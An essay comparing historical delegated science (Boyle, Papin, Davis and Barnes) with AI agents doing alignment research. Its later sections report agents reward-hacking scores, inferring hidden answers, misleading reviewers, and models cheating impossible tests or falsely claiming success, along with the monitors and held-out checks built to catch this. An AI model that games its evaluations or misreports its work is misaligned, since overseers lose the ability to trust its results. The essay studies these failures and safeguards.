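# Credit, verification and trust in delegated scientific work, from technicians and instruments to AI alignment research

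## Delegated work in science and the problem of checking it

Delegated scientific work is work that a scientist hands to another person or a machine and then relies on in results that appear under the scientist's name. The practice is as old as experimental science. Assistants worked Robert Boyle's air pump in the seventeenth century, hired clerks later calculated astronomical tables, and AI systems now run experiments for the companies that build them. The scientist responsible for the result has usually seen only part of how it was produced, and has to decide how much of the rest to check.

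Late in 1929, Marie Curie visited Columbia University in New York, where the physicist Bergen Davis and a doctoral student named Barnes were sending alpha particles (helium nuclei that radioactive material gives off) through a stream of electrons to find out when a particle would capture an electron. Barnes sat in a dark room and used a microscope to count the faint flashes the particles made when they hit a screen. The pair reported that capture happened only at certain sharply defined electron speeds, which the new wave mechanics could not easily explain. In a letter to her daughter Irène, quoted in *The Radioactivists* (Hughes, 1993), Curie wrote that the young assistant who did the counting "is really the person on whom rests the certainty" of the observations. She thought the work was important and was very impressed by the laboratory.

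Davis had checked Barnes's work by changing the experiment without telling him. One change concerned the direction of the particles' path, and Barnes noticed every change at once. But after Irving Langmuir, a scientist at General Electric, tested Barnes's counting in April 1930, informed physicists outside Columbia stopped believing in the effect.

Davis was the principal, the scientist who assigns the work and puts his name to the result. Barnes was the technician, in the broad sense of anyone who carries out scientific work for a principal: laboratory assistants, observers, people who scan film, and the "human computers" who calculated for pay, usually by written rules.

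Verification is any step that would show an error in the work if there were one. Curie's tour was not verification, because she would have been just as impressed if every count had been wrong.

To trust work is to rely on it without having checked it oneself. Trust comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, monitoring someone more means trusting them less, though perhaps only beyond a certain threshold.

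Credit is public recognition for work, and it does not always go to the people who did it. Historians who write about "invisible" workers in science often mean people who received no recognition, as Bangham and Kaplan explain in *Invisibility and Labour in the Human Sciences* (2016). Barnes received more recognition than most such workers, since physicists spoke of the "Davis-Barnes effect". However, the passage of Curie's letter that Hughes quotes names the professor (misspelt as "Davies") but not his assistant.

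### Why a principal cannot see the work

Sometimes the only obstacle to checking the work is that the principal is somewhere else. James Chadwick, at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, was not Barnes's principal, but he had the same difficulty. He could not understand even the apparatus from Barnes's published description, and when one of the Cambridge research students wrote to Barnes with questions, Barnes's reply was friendly but did not clear up the doubtful points. In April 1930 Chadwick wrote to Norman Feather, a Cambridge physicist who was spending the year in Baltimore, and asked him to look at the arrangement and "see if he knows what he is doing". Chadwick called it a nasty job, but it was possible because Feather could get there by train.

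Davis, by contrast, could not see what Barnes saw even when standing next to him. Only one person at a time can look into a microscope, the observer has to sit in the dark for about half an hour before starting, and a flash leaves nothing to inspect afterwards. Barnes reported counting more than 700,000 particles this way. A principal in that position needs a second observer or an instrument, and then has to decide whether to trust that observer or instrument.

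A principal can also watch some work from start to finish and still not be able to follow it. *Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, a physicist on the project, told Hardwig that the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and improvements to the accelerator, and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Sending somebody to look does not help much here, because the visitor would first have to learn how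 to do the work.

### Hardwig's argument that scientists depend on testimony

Hardwig used that paper to make a general point about knowledge. Suppose A has carried out an inquiry and has evidence for some claim. B has not, but has good reasons to think that A did the inquiry properly. Hardwig says B then has good reasons to believe the claim, though he admits that these reasons are odd because they are not evidence for the claim itself. The case for the claim gets no stronger when B finds out about A. If B passes the claim on to C, and C to D, somebody at the start of the chain still has to hold the evidence.

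B may also lack the training to do the inquiry, and may be unable to judge or even understand A's evidence when shown it. Hardwig thinks it can still be rational for B to believe the claim. Otherwise, a very large share of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and that share would grow as the society learned more. Checking A's credentials would only lengthen the chain of people B relies on, because B would have to ask other experts about A.

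Hardwig argues that scientists share this predicament with the public, even though they can go and look. Scientists do not repeat each other's experiments, he writes, "unless the experiment is important and something seems fishy about it", and nobody who insisted on assessing all the evidence personally would reach the front of a field. In the charm experiment, no single person held all the evidence. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence for them, or the team knows the result and no individual member does, and he leaves the choice to the reader.

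Kristina Rolin's *Trust in Science* cites a 1991 article by Hardwig for the point that scientists work in teams because gathering and analysing the evidence often takes more time or money than one scientist has. Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* reports another claim from the same article, that institutions often fail to punish fraud, or punish it to no effect, so fear of punishment cannot be what keeps scientists honest. Hardwig had been less worried in 1985, when he thought bias and bad faith mattered less among peers than between experts and the public, because biased or dishonest peers would be found out.

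Several philosophers have objected that people seldom trust others as blindly as Hardwig suggests. They usually have indirect evidence, such as several reports of the same thing, signs that an informant is honest and able, or an expert's record of successful predictions. Boaz Miller answers with a case in which two scientists each depend on a colleague and have exactly the same evidence about that colleague's reliability, but one colleague's data are sound and the other's are defective. Only the scientist whose colleague has sound data ends up knowing anything, so the difference must lie in what the colleague has, and neither scientist can detect it. Miller's answer seems right to the extent that it fits what happened at Columbia.

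In *Science Without Trust*, Edouard Machery (2025) accepts that scientists have to divide their labour but denies that they have to trust each other to do it. He defines trust more narrowly than the definition above. For Machery, trusting colleagues means acting and believing on the assumption that they have good reasons for what they report, whereas relying on them means assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. Baseball managers rely in this sense on hitters who miss more often than they hit. A lost hiker can likewise follow a stranger's uncertain directions, and will ask again on meeting someone else.

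Machery's laboratory case concerns a senior scientist whose postdoctoral researcher had been inventing data. After the first exciting results, she recalled, "I stopped reviewing his original data." Machery advises her to rely on people where she has genuine indicators of their competence and intentions, so that she can continue her research without having to trust them.

This is sound advice about attitude, but it mostly shifts the difficulty elsewhere. Davis had indicators, since Barnes was diligent and had passed the tests Davis set him. Those tests showed that Barnes noticed changes in what he saw, but not whether he counted more flashes when he expected more. The most useful part of Machery's reply may be that the hiker asks again, because asking again can reveal an error.

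### Alignment research as delegated work

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. Much of it looks like ordinary experimental work. Researchers test whether a model answers honestly, try to provoke it into behaving badly (red teaming), deliberately train faults into models to see whether a given method will find them, and examine a model's internal activity for signs of what it is doing.

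Developers would like AI agents to do a growing share of this work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes and criticises the plan. Under this plan, people first build an agent that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and satisfy themselves that it has no hidden aims. Many copies of the agent then help to study the next, more capable agent and estimate the probability that it has no hidden aims either. If that probability is high enough, the new agent joins the workforce and helps to assess its successor. People hand over more of the work at each round, until they act like a funding body that reads the reports on its grants.

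Delegating alignment research to AI is attractive because nobody yet knows how to align a system far more capable than people. If each increase in capability is small, the current agent may be able to do the research needed to align the next one. Automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments, already exist.

How well a principal can check such an agent depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues use the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success, and experts agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear test, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what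 makes something a picture of a bus, but anyone can recognise one. The worrying tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research has many of them.

Their reason is that safety is harder to measure than capability. A team trying to make a model more capable can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. But a team cannot test whether a powerful model is safe by putting it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens. It has to use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for a property nobody can measure directly, such as a score on an honesty test. Somebody then has to make a fuzzy judgement about how well the score indicates the model's conduct elsewhere. Tasks that look crisp can also involve such judgements. For example, an agent that does red teaming has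 to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did, and those decisions affect how useful the experiment is.

Crisp tasks do offer a way to catch cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for two models that newer ones have since overtaken. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. Since the tasks had no solution, any report of success had to be false. There is no similar check for a mistaken view of what an honesty score implies.

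The Columbia difficulties also recur in new forms. Agents can produce more research than a person could sit through. Models can pick up clues in a text, such as signs of who wrote it, that a human reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that people cannot follow, which would put every human principal in the position of Hardwig's B.

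### What a working check needs

Methods of checking delegated work range from a second calculation to a surprise visit. Whether they work depends largely on five conditions.

1. There has to be something to compare the work with. Two research students in Cambridge repeated the Columbia experiment with an electrical counter in place of the human eye, which gave Chadwick a second set of numbers.
2. The work and the comparison should not share the same errors. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, argue that each additional expert who checks a proof makes it safer to use, because different experts check in different ways.
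3. The worker must be unable to tell a test from ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for hidden aims and names the file "scheming_test", so that the model under test can learn what is going on.
4. Somebody has to lose by bad work, and be able to do something about it. Chadwick took the trouble to write to Baltimore about results that conflicted with earlier work by Ernest Rutherford, the head of his own laboratory.
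5. There has to be time to correct a mistake before it does serious harm. Nineteenth-century physicists could afford to believe in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and Einstein's theory of 1905 disposed of it, whereas developers who wrongly judge an AI system safe may, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, release it before anyone finds the error.

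## How AI systems now do alignment research and how their results are checked

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents worked as the technicians. The agents chose methods, wrote code, ran experiments and decided what to try next. People picked the problems, set the scores that would count as success, and built the checks. Both studies used tasks that let a computer score a result as soon as an agent submitted it.

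### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small-scale version of this with two models. A small model, the teacher, labels a set of examples and gets many of them wrong. A larger model, the student, then trains on those labels. A student that simply imitates its teacher will repeat the teacher's mistakes, so the problem is to find a training method that makes the student better than the teacher.

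The study's measure of success was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR). It combines three accuracy figures from the same test: the teacher's ($w$), the student's after learning from the teacher ($s$), and the student's after learning from the correct answers instead ($c$).

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% if trained on correct answers. If training on the teacher's labels gets the student to 65%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

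Calculating a PGR requires the correct answers, which Wen and colleagues had and withheld from the agents. People supervising a system that really knew more than they did might have no correct answers to check its work against.

The study used three tasks: choosing the better of two chatbot replies, checking whether a solution to a maths problem is right, and checking whether a piece of code is right. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 started on the same task. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, a store for code, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of answers. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent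 work.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two people only adjusted published methods, while the agents worked far longer and could invent new ones. Still, the gap is very large, and the agents needed little direction. Each got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. They performed worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps (propose ideas, write a plan, write the code).

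Many of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a slower rate, and scored 0.68. Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, combined this with the student's own first guess, trained the student on the result, and scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues understood all the methods, and report that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. That put them in a better position than Hardwig's B, who cannot judge the evidence.

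### How far the April result held up

The figure of 0.97 should be read with some caution. A held-out test is one that the principal keeps from the worker and uses only to judge the finished work. The agents never received the correct answers to the test, but they could ask the server for a score as often as they liked, and over hundreds of hours they learned from those scores which changes helped. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had, in effect, developed their methods partly on the test.

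They therefore took two of the best methods from the chat task and tried them on maths and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods scored about half as much. The other scored 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor on code.

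A trial on a production model went less well. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and the score rose by half a point, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as the agents' most effective method. The paper identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the highest-scoring method would have done. The researchers suspect that their simple way of reading out the model's preferences was at fault, but they also accept that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

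Some of the agents' methods were plainly reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. On the maths task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose that answer without using the teacher. On the code task, an agent ran the code against some tests to see whether it worked. Other agents trained the same model repeatedly with different random numbers and kept the luckiest version, or used the server's scores to work out a few of the hidden answers. The researchers disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the hacks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

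Testing on new questions did not expose all of these shortcuts either. If the most common answer is usually right in one collection of maths problems, it will probably be right in another, and Wen and colleagues found that several such shortcuts carried over to their harder test sets.

Running code is also an excellent way to find out whether it works. It counted as cheating here only because the purpose was to learn how a strong model can benefit from a weak teacher. The PGR does not measure whether a method serves that purpose, so someone had to examine the method and decide. Even this clearly defined task therefore required a subjective judgement, and Anthropic concludes that people will need to inspect agents' methods as well as their results.

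### Ten alignment failures

The August study gave agents something closer to a developer's ordinary work, which was to take a model with a known fault and train the fault out of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults:

- sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief)
- jailbreaks (helping with a harmful request when someone disguises it)
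- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document)
- deception
- hallucination
- power seeking
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The models they repaired were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and each attempt could use one processor for about 30 minutes.

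Each fault had three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline here is the untrained model's score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the root of their product. A method that covers 80% of the distance on one benchmark and none on another scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%.

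When Chen and colleagues let a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the team's best method covered 71% of the distance on that benchmark, but 2% and minus 12% on two others that the team had not worked on. The agents had learned to pass a particular test without making the model much safer.

The gains were more general when several benchmarks were used. The best methods covered between 26% and 96% of the distance, depending on the fault. Each fault also had a held-out benchmark, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers used the held-out scores to pick one of the leading methods for each fault. They then applied it to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the benefit persisted. They also tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another and a model then grades the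 conversation. In these audits, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault.

The Petri results are also a reason not to give too much weight to the top of the rankings. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The audit detected no improvement from the agents' work to get from the middle of the ranking to the top. Chen and colleagues tested only two faults this way and do not settle on an explanation.

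### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The participants had up to eight hours for each idea, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

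The research team carried out each human idea as written, and the people who proposed the ideas could not see how they performed and try again. The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at fixing a fault. Because the scores are somewhat random, the best of 150 will also overstate how well that attempt works. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the same paper with a more cautious title, calls the human ideas "one-shot".

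A chart in Anthropic's summary of the August study shows agents covering 85% of the distance on deception and people covering 20%, but it compares the agents' best method with the average of six people's proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was much smaller, at 20%, according to the same summary.

It is also unclear whether the agents had better ideas. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method shared a core idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique. The agents seem to have won mostly by trying many variations on methods people had already invented.

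Chen and colleagues had agents run 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and both kinds did about equally well. The researchers suggest that current agents may not need research guidance from experienced people. But every search also began with a survey of the published literature, so none of the agents worked without human ideas.

### A weaker model training a stronger one

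Another experiment comes close to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score across all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

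This is an impressive result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiments, in which the researchers kept Petri back as a final test. Here the 65% is the Petri score that Sonnet 5 was working to improve, so a fresh test might well give a lower figure. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. Nobody tested whether the repairs would survive further training on other tasks.

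### The checks in the August study

Chen and colleagues knew that earlier agents had cheated, and they put checks at several points in the work.

Before training a model, the agent had to write a short paper describing its reasoning, data and training procedure and citing at least five related works. The system then locked the text and later posted it unchanged beside the score, so an agent could not claim afterwards that it had expected a lucky result. The papers also let people see what an agent had tried without rerunning the experiment.

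Another copy of Opus 4.8 reviewed the agent's code. It approved a method only if none of the training data came from the agent, a more capable model or the benchmarks. A separate AI reviewer compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the paper left out anything a reader would need to repeat the work. Approval covered only that exact program, so an agent that edited its code had to apply again. The code reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it may have tended to miss the same things.

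In April the agents submitted answers, which let some of them work out the hidden ones. In August they submitted a trained model, and a separate program tested it and returned only overall scores. The agents knew which benchmark scores they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions.

The held-out questions were stored under a separate user account, and only the evaluator had permission to read them, so the protection did not depend on the agents' good behaviour. The agents also did not learn which benchmark the researchers had held out.

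After each run, an AI monitor read the complete record of every agent's work, including its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The records were too long to read at once, so the monitor scored them piece by piece for suspicious conduct. Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious record in full. These checks found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had repeated an unchanged method to get a luckier score. The rest involved forbidden training data or attempts to mislead a reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none is among the methods that the study reports.

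The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that this was most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

These safeguards meet some of the conditions of a working check better than Davis's tests of Barnes did. The agents' work could be compared with a held-out benchmark that they could not prepare for. The reviewers were the weaker safeguard, because they were AI models closely related or identical to the agents.

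### What the capability check could miss

A repair that made the model refuse every request would stop it from helping with harmful ones but leave it useless, so the evaluator tested whether each repair had damaged the model's general ability. It used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 tests of whether the model followed instructions exactly, and compared the scores with those of the untrained model.

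With so few questions, each score could be wrong by about six points in either direction. The evaluator rejected a method only if the two scores' error ranges did not overlap, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Smaller losses could pass, and some probably did. The model scored worse at following instructions with all ten winning methods, and with five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten looks more like a real decline.

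Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but cannot show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic is less careful in its summary, where it says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", though it warns that the methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured.

In a larger experiment, such a check changed which submission won. Twelve agents worked for a week to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The submission with the highest safety score got 48 points, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best submission that passed all the checks got 22. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved the same problem. The researchers had included a check for it only because they expected agents to raise their safety scores this way.

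### What was crisp and what people still judged

The agents had a clearly defined task in both studies because they only had to raise a number, but people chose what that number would measure. In August they chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, and before accepting a benchmark they read about 25 of its examples and 25 answers from a model. Some benchmarks used a mechanical scoring rule. In others a language model graded the answers, so the agents received a definite score even though the underlying question was fuzzy.

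Chen and colleagues say that the work is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a repair works. In the version with the more cautious title, they say instead that benchmarks fixed in advance replace *open-ended* human judgement. This wording is better, because fallible people chose the benchmarks and still have to judge what a good score implies about a model in use. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or very rare fault may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to work on. They also accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, where Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to go unnoticed.

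### How often agents finish ordinary research tasks

The Anthropic studies concern a few carefully prepared problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers the tasks the company's researchers give to agents in their daily work. Most of these tasks are general AI research, and alignment is only one part of it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

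Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. People can usually tell whether such code works, so a crisp task can still be too hard for an agent to do reliably.

In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes the September figures more reliable for tasks with clear criteria for success, but it also excludes many tasks without them, where a wrong result is hardest to recognise. OpenAI changed its method before the November report. In September it also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

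According to the September report, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on the model GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

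Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate.

Researchers who supervise agents this way cannot watch the work as it happens. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher each day, on average, and that most researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day.

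## Choosing, knowing and vouching for an assistant

Before AI agents, scientists who could not watch all of an assistant's work often relied on knowing the assistant. They had trained the person, worked beside them for years, or heard good things from a colleague, and they vouched for the results to others. Robert Boyle ran his laboratory this way in the second half of the seventeenth century, and he was unusually frank about which experiments he had seen himself.

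### Boyle, Hooke and Papin

Boyle used an air pump to study how things behave when most of the air around them is gone. Robert Hooke, then his paid assistant, did most of the work of building the first one in 1659. *Pump and Circumstance*, by the historian Steven Shapin (1984), explains how it worked. A glass vessel of about 30 quarts sat on top of a brass cylinder with a piston inside. The operator opened a stopcock between the two and wound the piston down, which drew air into the cylinder. The operator then closed the stopcock, unplugged a valve in the cylinder and wound the piston back up to push the air out. Each round removed more air, until the piston became too hard to move. The pump tended to leak at the joint and around the piston, so the results depended on how well somebody had sealed it.

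According to Shapin, in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, Boyle rarely, if ever, handled his experimental apparatus himself. He paid "laborants", "operators" and "chemical servants" to do it, and he left most of them unnamed in his books.

The French inventor Denis Papin had more responsibility than most assistants. He carried out the air-pump trials for a book that Boyle published in 1680, and Boyle asked him to write them all up as if he had made and observed them by his own skill. Papin also interpreted some of the results, and Boyle admitted that a few of the book's inferences "owe themselves more to my assistant than to me". The English edition of 1682 was nevertheless published as *A continuation of new experiments physico-mechanical*, "by the honourable Robert Boyle".

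Boyle told his readers why they could rely on work that Papin had done. He wrote that he had "cause enough to trust his skill and diligence". He had also been "always present at the making of the chief experiments", and at some of the lesser ones, to see whether Papin did everything as he wanted.

Boyle trusted Papin with some experiments and supervised others. When he supervised, he could have caught a badly fitted glass or a wrong reading. But Papin knew when Boyle was in the room, so his care then was weak evidence of his care when unsupervised. Boyle was also watching for departures from his own wishes, so if Boyle had misunderstood how the pump behaved, Papin could have followed his instructions perfectly and both would have been wrong.

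### Why readers accepted the results

Few of Boyle's readers could test his claims, because air pumps were so expensive that only a handful existed in the 1660s. When Boyle prepared a sequel seven years after the first trials, he had heard of only one or two other pumps that anyone had got to work.

Shapin argues that readers relied on Boyle's social position. English gentlemen generally assumed that other gentlemen told the truth. A gentleman had his own income and nobody could order him to say anything, so he seemed free to report what he believed. A servant depended on an employer, so people could suspect him of saying whatever he was paid to say. Boyle worried about facing the same suspicion. One reason he gave for not becoming a clergyman was that sceptics dismissed the clergy's arguments because the clergy were paid to make them.

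In Shapin's account, this is why Boyle's technicians "made the machines work, but they could not make knowledge". Their observations counted once Boyle had put his name to them. The Royal Society, the London society for experimental science that Boyle helped found, took rank just as seriously. In 1667 its members wanted to transfuse sheep's blood into a man and needed someone who could report how it felt. They chose Arthur Coga, who was considered expendable because he was poor and possibly mad, but whose report people might believe because he was a Cambridge graduate.

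Boyle strengthened his own word by naming other people who had been present. For the experiment he considered the most important of the first series, he named the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren. He compared this to a murder trial, in which one witness could not convict a man but two could, even if the second was no more believable than the first. Hooke drafted a procedure under which witnesses to an experiment at the Royal Society would sign its record. Boyle also described his experiments in enough detail for readers to picture them, which Shapin calls "virtual witnessing".

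Experiments had few witnesses. Thomas Sprat, the Royal Society's publicist, wrote of sixty or a hundred people confirming a result, but Shapin puts the usual attendance at no more than forty, and Boyle never named more than three witnesses to an experiment. Three mathematicians could confirm what the pump did while they watched it, but they knew nothing about what happened when only the assistants were there.

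Shapin finds that Boyle repeatedly blamed assistants in his books for exploding pumps, impure materials and badly ground glass. A principal would notice all of these failures without looking for them. A slightly misread scale would have produced a believable number and no complaint, so the complaints are a poor guide to how often Boyle's assistants made mistakes.

### Objections to Shapin's account

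Shapin reports a qualification from the historian Peter Dear, who found evidence that people of low rank could make credible witnesses because they had less theory to defend. Shapin replies that few people expressed this view, and Dear agrees that it counted for less than the belief that gentlemen were trustworthy. Boyle dismissed the reports of "ignorant divers" about pressure under water in one work but relied on what divers told him in another.

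The historian Heilbron objected more broadly to related work by Shapin and Simon Schaffer, pointing out that experimenters in Florence, Rome and Paris also had trustworthy observers witness their experiments. He did not reject the explanation for the Royal Society, but he thought that only a comparison with the Continent could show what was peculiar to England. If witnessing was common in places with different manners, the English code of honour cannot be the whole reason for it.

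Boyle's praise of Papin supports the same conclusion, because he praised Papin's skill and diligence, and neither follows from rank. Elsewhere he wrote that a witness needs knowledge of the matter and faithfulness in reporting what he knows. Boyle's honour could at best assure readers that he was reporting faithfully. To keep the pump from leaking, he needed to know how good his assistants were.

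### How principals judged skill

The most reliable way to know an assistant was to work with them for a long time. Hooke had been Boyle's assistant for several years when the Royal Society made him its curator of experiments in November 1662, and the Society thanked Boyle for giving him up. Hooke then took technicians of his own into his lodgings at Gresham College, where he treated them as something between sons and apprentices. Three of them became fellows of the Society and one succeeded him as curator.

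Vouching for a guest took much less time than learning whether an assistant could run an air pump, because a letter was enough to establish that the guest was a gentleman. In 1685 a visitor brought Boyle a letter of introduction. It praised the visitor's merit in general terms and named him as the eldest son of a diplomat and the brother-in-law of the Danish king's envoy, but it didn't mention any technical ability.

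### Skill that resists being written down

This is partly because much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully put it into words. *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994), Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky's observational study of technicians in biology laboratories, describes this kind of skill. The technicians turned physical material, such as cells, into data that scientists could use, and they had to work out what was wrong when a procedure failed. They learned much of this by handling the materials and machines.

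Caitlin Wylie found an extreme case among fossil preparators, the technicians who remove rock from fossils and repair the bones, a job she had done as a student. In her essay in the volume edited by Bangham and Kaplan, she reports that preparators have no protocols or authoritative manuals. They choose their own tools and methods, and they decide what is fossil and what is rock, which can be almost the same colour. *Preparing Dinosaurs* (Wylie, 2021) lists other choices, such as how much rock to leave in place, whether to use a glue that will decay, and whether to sculpt replacements for missing bones. Scientific papers rarely describe these choices.

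Wylie watched a researcher bring in a slab containing tiny mammal bones and ask a preparator whether it was feasible to get them out. The preparator thought aloud, "A little acid?", and went off to try it. The researcher gave no instructions, though Wylie had expected to find researchers ordering preparators about.

Most researchers do not know how to prepare a fossil, so they leave much of the judging of preparators to other preparators, who train novices and often select new staff. Researchers receive every finished specimen and may notice a crack or a clumsy repair, but any bone that the preparator mistook for rock and scraped away is gone.

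Wylie also qualifies Shapin's picture of the invisible technician by arguing that leaving preparators out of papers helps protect their independence. If researchers had to describe the preparation in print, they would probably supervise it more closely, and might order preparators to use methods that the researchers themselves understood poorly. Preparators therefore have a good reason to prefer obscurity, but leaving them out gives readers of the paper less to check.

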